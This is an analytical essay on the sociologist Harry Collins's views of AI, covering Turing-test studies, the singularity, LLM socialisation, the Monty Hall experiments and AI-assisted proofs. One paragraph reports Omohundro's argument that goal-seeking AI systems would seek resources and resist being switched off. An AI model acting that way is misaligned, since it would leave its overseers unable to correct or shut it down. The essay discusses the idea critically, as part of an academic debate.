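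Collins promised in 2021 that if a machine passed a demanding test, he would be "delighted and ready to say that human intelligence has been simulated artificially". His condition was that the builders should aim for real fluency in the hardest, most context-dependent tests rather than for tricks that impress an audience.

Three later studies can be compared with Collins's conditions. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, asked each judge to chat with a person and a model at the same time and then identify the person. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar test in Finnish, expecting a small language and its slang to expose the model. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave a system ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it impersonate him to people who knew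 him.

| Test | Length | Judges | Questions | How often judges picked the real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins's conditions | Extended | Highly skilled | Wide-ranging | No better than chance, for a pass |
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | Students and paid online participants | Anything | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-5 | 15 minutes | Paid online participants | Anything | 41% |
| Segersven and Henttonen, ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes | Volunteers from a Finnish university's database | Anything | 47%, with 8% undecided |
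| Wellyanto and colleagues | Up to 10 minutes | Friends and colleagues of the person imitated | On a set topic | 65% |

The Finnish test looks closest to what Collins asked for, but each participant was also answering someone else's questions, and the judges asked only about five each. Segersven and Henttonen scored it with the formula from Collins's own Imitation Game, in which 1 means that every verdict was right and 0 means chance:

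(17 correct − 16 incorrect) / 36 verdicts = 0.03

With so few verdicts, the result is also compatible with judges who are right nearly two times in three. The 65% in the last row comes from only 20 rounds, so it could also be due to chance.

The Finnish result is awkward for Collins. Earlier experiments had found that even Somali Finns who grew up in Finland had difficulty passing as members of the majority, yet a machine that had never lived in any society passed. The two results are not quite comparable, because judges who are looking for a machine pay attention to different things. Language had been the most reliable clue in games between people, but judges looking for a machine cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only two.

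Collins could also question how much help the machines received. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when Jones and Bergen told it to play an introverted young person who used slang, but in only 36% without that instruction. This objection applies much less to the Finnish study, where the model wrote its own instructions and the researchers added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's.

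His insistence on skilled judges has more support. The students, who could ask one another about campus life, were harder to fool than the online participants. Judges who typed nonsense or said something strange were among the most accurate, which gives some support to Collins's idea of testing machines with broken speech, although these may have been better judges anyway. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (2025), Segersven and Arminen had rock climbers question ChatGPT-4, an older model. It passed as a climber on several topics but not when they asked about bodily experience. This result fits Dreyfus's theory better than Collins's, but it may not hold for newer models, since questions about physical surroundings gave the Finnish judges no advantage.

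Machines are easier to detect in speech than in writing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. But Collins's test is written, so this result doesn't mean that machines fail it.

Machines have therefore passed the ordinary Turing test, but nobody has yet given them the one Collins described. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more with expert judges as the next step.

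### Three reasons to doubt the singularity

In the interview with Richards, Collins granted that computers might build other computers that became cleverer and cleverer, but he saw no reason to expect them to overtake people. He said nobody knows how to build a machine with a human sensitivity to context, or even how people acquire it.

This argument assumes that builders must understand an ability before they can produce it. Evolution produced human sensitivity to context without any understanding, and engineers can train a network to do something without knowing how it does it. Machines may also speed up AI research without much of this sensitivity, because much of that research consists of well-specified tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster.

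Collins could reply that somebody has already settled the context of a well-specified task. Faster research also would not amount to a singularity by itself, because each round of improvement would have to make the next one come sooner. But if AI can help to improve AI in this way, nobody has to solve the problem of socialisation first.

His second reason was that intelligence is not a single quantity that brings more power as it increases. AlphaZero's mastery of Go gave it no ability to hold a conversation. This is a fair objection to anyone who ranks mice, people and computers on a single scale, but a singularity doesn't require such a scale. It would be enough for machines to surpass people at the jobs involved in making better machines, such as designing chips, writing software and running experiments. Collins also said rather little about what intelligence is. Timms (2018), in *Computer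 says*, a review for the British Psychological Society, noted that the word isn't in the book's index.

The third reason concerns motive. Collins thought that the idea of brilliant, power-mad beings came from James Bond films, and he pointed out that the monks of Tibet are not power-mad. A wish to dominate would have to come from a culture, and machines would get their culture from people. This is only mildly reassuring, as Collins recognised in 2021 when he wrote that a society of machines might follow the example of human violence and that it was "probably sensible not to try to make Level V".

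The standard reply is that a dangerous machine needs neither a human-like culture nor a wish for power. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system pursuing almost any goal, however peaceful, will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Researchers can dispute whether real systems pursue goals that single-mindedly, but Collins's argument about culture doesn't apply to Omohundro's claim. Collins's own account of Level I also undermines his argument, because he wrote that simple devices with hardly any intelligence could destroy us by accident if they were in charge of power stations and missile launchers.

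### The Surrender and the book's critics

Collins was less worried about the singularity than about what he called the Surrender, in which people defer to computers that understand less than they do. His example was an airline's computer that treated Harry Collins and Harold Collins as different people, so he had to buy another ticket. A clerk with the authority to overrule the computer could have fixed this at once.

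Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thought the Surrender should not have been in the book's subtitle, because Collins hardly developed it. Psychologists study the same behaviour under the name automation bias and know a good deal about how to reduce it, but Baum found none of their work in the book. He also found little about AI techniques, especially the alternatives to deep learning, and noted that Collins's own publications made up about half of the short bibliography. He recommended Marcus and Davis for a fuller critique.

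Baum thought that Collins was probably right about the limits of deep learning in handling language. He repeated one of the book's experiments, in which Google Translate turned the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg" into Chinese and back. Collins had got "I'm on short legs" and Baum got something similar, though a translation through Hindi, the language of a cricketing country, had returned the phrase intact. Baum was less convinced that a machine had to live in society. He had surveyed specialists in general-purpose AI about a decade earlier, and most of them thought that a system limited to text or voice would probably be enough. The success of language models since then supports their view more than Collins's.

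Baum's other main complaint was about ethics. Collins wanted AI researchers to work more like gravitational-wave physicists, who spent five months looking for mistakes in their first detection before announcing it. He had reason to want this, since the company behind GPT-3, an early large language model, had refused to let Marcus and Davis test it. Baum called the comparison bad advice because AI affects society far more directly than gravitational waves do, and AI researchers had already neglected those effects. Collins weakened his case by telling Richards that many people obsessed with ethics are "scoundrels", although he was mostly complaining about the paperwork that sociologists face. The two men's demands are compatible, however, because researchers who looked harder for their own mistakes would also be better placed to prevent harm.

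Timms agreed that human-like AI was distant but thought that Collins had misjudged the danger by relying on sociology alone. He argued that it makes no sense to call computers stupid or clever, since they apply rules people have made. For him, the real threat was the power computers give people in large organisations to run everyone else's lives without ever facing them. The airline ticket example fits Timms's reading at least as well as Collins's. A Level III machine would understand that Harry was Harold, but the airline could still have it charge him for a new ticket.

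## Large language models and the revised argument, 2023–2026

Collins had said for decades that nobody knew how to socialise a machine. In 2024, after the success of large language models such as ChatGPT, he conceded that machines based on neural networks were "undergoing something much closer to human socialisation" than earlier AI. An expert system's rules stayed the same when society changed, whereas a network can in principle keep learning from new text. He now objects that learning from internet text is a poor substitute for growing up in a society.

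### A reader without a childhood

Collins pictures society as groups within groups, like a cauliflower whose florets are made of smaller florets. The largest group shares what almost everyone in a society knows, such as the native language, the moral code and what counts as dirty. Scientists form a smaller group inside it, physicists a smaller one still, and gravitational-wave physicists one of the smallest. People join each group through socialisation, and what they know depends on the groups they have belonged to, much as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid around it.

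Children normally learn spoken language and moral ideas from their family, then writing and some technical concepts at school, and then specialist skills at a university or in a job. An LLM learns from text, so it starts partway through the school stage. Collins thinks it misses the lesson that the others depend on. A parent who shows a baby a rattle calls it a rattle every time. If the parent called it a dog the next day and a father the day after, the baby would never learn to name things, and might never get the idea that some descriptions are true. Collins admits that he is speculating, and he offers no evidence from research on how infants learn words.

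The internet has no such consistency, and people with fringe opinions often write the most. An LLM uses all of this text to predict what is likely to come next. Its grammar is excellent because nearly everyone online writes fluently, but its facts are unreliable because people online disagree. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of other people's books.

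Many critics would blame such mistakes on a lack of consciousness. Collins asks them to imagine a conscious newborn, miraculously able to read, whose only upbringing is reading the whole internet. He thinks this child would not form a stable picture of the world either.

Developers add values afterwards. They write example answers, pay people to rank the machine's attempts, and train the network to produce what the rankers prefer. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation and sees it as a return to old-fashioned AI, in which people put the rules in by hand. The comparison is misleading because the rankers write no rules and the network generalises from their examples, which is closer to correcting a child than to programming an expert system. Collins partly anticipates this point in a footnote, saying that people also learn from correction but already have the ideas of truth and consistency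 to build on.

Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, credit LLMs with more social knowledge than this. They analysed a 2023 conversation in which the journalist Kevin Roose asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot for its internal code name. The chatbot refused, but apologised and gave a reason, as a polite English speaker would. The researchers concluded that such models have fairly robust representations of the social and cultural side of language. Their evidence is a single conversation, and they inferred the representations from the chatbot's words without looking inside the network. The chatbot also later declared its love for Roose, who could not get it to change the subject. But if a network can learn from text when to apologise, Collins needs to show which parts of an upbringing it cannot learn that way.

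### Machines that bring people up

Collins finds the opposite process, in which machines socialise people, far more terrifying than the singularity. He writes that people who spend their days with fluent machines may absorb the machines' values without noticing, whereas slaves know they are enslaved and can revolt. The machines would have either no values at all or the values of whoever controls them, currently the rich owners of a few companies.

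Collins's evidence is mainly an analogy with social media. The American sociologist James Evans (2026) offers more direct evidence in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. In 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, claims that something has no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release, and the range of ideas narrowed. The timing fits Collins's fear, although it does not prove that chatbots caused these changes.

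Collins also allows that a machine might one day have a proper childhood. He compares this to the attempts to raise the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky with human language. Neither ape made much progress, probably because they lacked the right brain and the anatomy for speech, and he thinks computers are more promising. A machine would have to understand speech and recognise objects about as well as a physically disabled child does. He no longer thinks this is beyond future technology, a large change from 2010, when he could not say how anyone would begin.

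### The referee who called the paper outdated

An anonymous referee, whom Collins calls α, said that the 2024 paper was out of date before publication. A newer ChatGPT had not repeated the mistakes about Collins's books, and α believed that newer models updated themselves continually. Collins printed his response to α as the second half of the paper. He wrote that one good answer from ChatGPT might be luck, or that developers might have added a check against lists of real books. If they had actually stopped it from making things up, he wanted to know how, because the method would reveal something about socialisation.

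Collins admitted that, although he had twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, he would have no hope of passing as an AI researcher. He wished he understood the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. He thought outside critics should still act as a "red team" by saying what machines will never do without some missing ingredient, so that everyone learns something when the critics turn out to be wrong.

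This is a good defence of making bold predictions, provided the critic accepts when they have failed. Asking α for the mechanism goes too far, because α could show that an example no longer held without knowing the mechanism.

In June 2026 Collins returned to the subject in a paper with Robert Evans, Paul Newbury and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University. They sort the failures of LLMs into 13 kinds, with an example of each, and attribute them mainly to the sources from which the machines get their information. Three kinds concern reflexivity, the habit of judging one's own competence before speaking. Four arise in interactions with users, and six are simple technical mistakes.

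Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes two ideas from the paper. The first is that people acquire a "classroom sensibility", a sense of when evidence is sufficient and when to admit they do not know. The second is that LLMs instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. The description is apt, but the tendency may have a cause other than a lack of schooling. If developers reward a confident guess more than an honest "I don't know", they will get a machine that guesses, and they could improve it by changing the rewards. One example of each failure is also not enough to show how common it is.

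### How physicists dismiss a paper

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) look to the frontier of science for the socialisation that these models lack. They draw on a 2014 study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor. The paper attacked the standard detectors, which send laser light through a vacuum. One physicist called it professionally done, with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations, but none of the physicists intended to follow it up.

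Their reasons had little to do with the equations. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and he had achieved little in science. The journal's authors mostly cited one another, and something about the paper's style was wrong. The paper was also a typical attack on relativity, a subject past its "sell-by date". Collins added that their training had taught them where to direct their attention. He and Thorne call these judgements almost entirely tacit. They think physicists learn them from conversations that LLMs cannot join, which is also how physicists learned to ignore Joseph Weber's 1996 paper.

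That seems overstated, since most of these reasons leave traces in publication and citation records. *Automating the Horae* (2016), a study of the physicists' online archive, quotes the archive's founder, Paul Ginsparg, on a neural network that quickly identifies bad papers. He also admitted that the system immediately flags outdated topics. Software was therefore making part of this judgement more than a decade ago.

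Collins and Thorne are more convincing about exceptions. Because Weber had earned some respect, physicists considered his claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed. A filter based on what is common in the literature would reject every radical idea along with the crank ones. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), a test of how well LLMs judge papers, uses 300 papers from six disciplines and an index computed from bibliographic records. Those records contain little information about a new idea that nobody has yet discussed in print.

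Collins and Thorne did not give the fringe paper to any LLM. Orange Pill Wiki's *Collins and Thorne (2026)* wrongly describes their work as a test of LLMs on this kind of reasoning. Collins and Thorne consider what would happen if an LLM sat among the physicists and listened, as Collins did for 45 years. They think it might pick up a good deal but, like Collins, would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics.

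### Goats after the apocalypse

Their experiment used the Monty Hall problem, named after an American game-show host. One of three boxes contains a car, and the other two each contain a goat. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining box.

| Where the car is | Chance | Sticking wins | Switching wins |
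|---|---|---|---|
| In the contestant's box | 1/3 | Car | Goat |
| In one of the other two | 2/3 | Goat | Car |

In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 20 LLMs what a contestant in the Monty Hall problem should do if the few survivors of an apocalypse were playing. In the standard problem the contestant wants the car and should switch doors. A survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car that would soon run out of petrol. That contestant should stick with the first door, which hides a goat with probability 2/3.

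All 20 LLMs advised switching. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might have changed the value of the prizes, which was the point of the question. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne kept did consider this, including two who wrongly thought that the odds were now even. One of the ten explained, "It's about context, innit?"

The comparison was not quite fair, because Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which would have drawn their attention to whatever was new. The LLMs received only the new question. Collins and Thorne also dropped four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. Even if all four count as failures, people did far better, with 10 out of 14 succeeding against none of the 20 LLMs. But the 20 systems came from only about ten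 companies, with six from OpenAI and four from Google, so they were not 20 independent attempts.

Collins and Thorne connect the result to "overshadowing", in which a model fails to account for a change to a text because the original is so common. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was asked about a cat described as dead when it went into a box, and gave it a 50% chance of being alive when somebody opened the box. The answer evidently followed the many discussions of Schrödinger's cat, a physics thought experiment that begins with a live cat.

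### Can the explanation fail?

Collins and Thorne predicted that LLMs would handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of their paper's publication, because people had discussed the answer online or developers had put it in by hand, not because the machines had become cleverer. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall problem were made of glass, and it still advised switching without looking. Later versions got this right, which Collins and Thorne explain in the same way.

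This explanation fits every outcome, because it attributes a machine's success to somebody having written the answer down and its failure to nobody having done so yet. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot check whether the answer was there. As with the trophy sentences, asking newer models the same question would settle little now that the answer is in print. A fairer test would use unpublished puzzles, or a model whose training data predates the puzzle's publication.

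Collins came close to such a test himself. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, so the contestant could see where they had gone. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, and he and Thorne call its success a puzzle. They could argue that it had learned from discussions of the glass doors, but it would still have applied an idea from one problem to another, which is much of what people mean by reasoning.

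In another, more promising test, they asked a panel of LLMs whether vaccines cause autism and got the answer no from every one. They plan to keep asking while Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, pursues his own research programme on autism. If many poor papers changed the answers, that would support their view that LLMs follow the written record.

The weaker of the paper's two further claims is that some apparent improvements come from new text, although better designs and training help too. This is surely true. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* defends a related view, that the models reorganise information people have created, somewhat as markets and bureaucracies do. The stronger claim is that LLMs fail as soon as they are asked new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. That claim can be tested, and there is now evidence against it from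 mathematics.

### Closed problems and new language

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026), Collins distinguished closed problems from open ones. In a closed problem, people have already settled the rules or agreed which data to trust, and computers can then discover things that no human could. Collins puts chess, mathematics and predicting how proteins fold in this class. In an open problem, scientists still have to decide what to look for and what counts as a result, decisions that others had made for BACON.

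Collins calls whole fields that are nearly closed "hypernormal sciences." Their methods and assumptions are so settled that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. His example is molecular biology. He sees no reason why machines should not contribute to its research front, where time and resources limit progress.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Programs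 had checked every step, but the communities relied on experts who had earlier vetted the wording of the hypothesis itself, so in Collins's terms people had closed the problem before the machine began.

His distinction therefore still holds, but the stronger claim in his paper with Thorne does not. Collins and Thorne had written that LLMs were at PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought, yet no literature contained this proof. Human guidance explains part of the success. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. But Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

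Mathematicians still do not understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Although mathematicians have the answer to whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, Collins could say that they do not yet have knowledge of the proof as a community.

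His argument about language concerns the same gap. According to the essay's introduction, scientists need to belong to a community that can invent new language for unforeseen problems, so a machine outside such communities can never make a genuine discovery. Collins had explained in 2024 how small research teams do this. They meet often, learn to trust one another, and develop words for their new concepts and procedures.

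A machine can easily coin a term, so the hard part must be getting a community to adopt it. But if nothing counts as a discovery until people have taken it up, neither a machine nor a human genius could make one alone. The claim would then be true mostly because of how Collins defines discovery. It is more informative about machines if it means that they cannot tell which new concepts are worth adopting.

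Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind also doubts that language models can invent new axioms, but he proposes a different remedy. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* describes his plan to give an AI a simulated world where it can try things such as cutting a lift's cable. He wants to give AI something like physical experience, which puts him nearer to Dreyfus than to Collins.

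Research on whales shows how people and machines can divide the work in an empirical science. In a talk for OpenAI, a researcher described finding a previously unknown feature of whale communication by looking inside neural networks. The networks helped to reveal the pattern, but a person chose the question and judged that the pattern was a real feature of the whales' calls. This division of work fits Collins's argument, though a single case cannot show that it is necessary.

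James Evans's study offers broader evidence on whether machines can judge which ideas are worth pursuing. He had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that LLMs had generated from the scientists' own papers. The LLMs did worst in fields with many competing approaches, where theories keep changing and interpretation depends on context, roughly as Collins would predict. The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, so their ratings are not a pure measure of quality. But when Evans trained a fairly small model on the ratings, it predicted the scientists' judgements up to 27% better than the leading models did, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. A machine can apparently learn some of a community's taste from recorded judgements, without taking part in the community's discussions.
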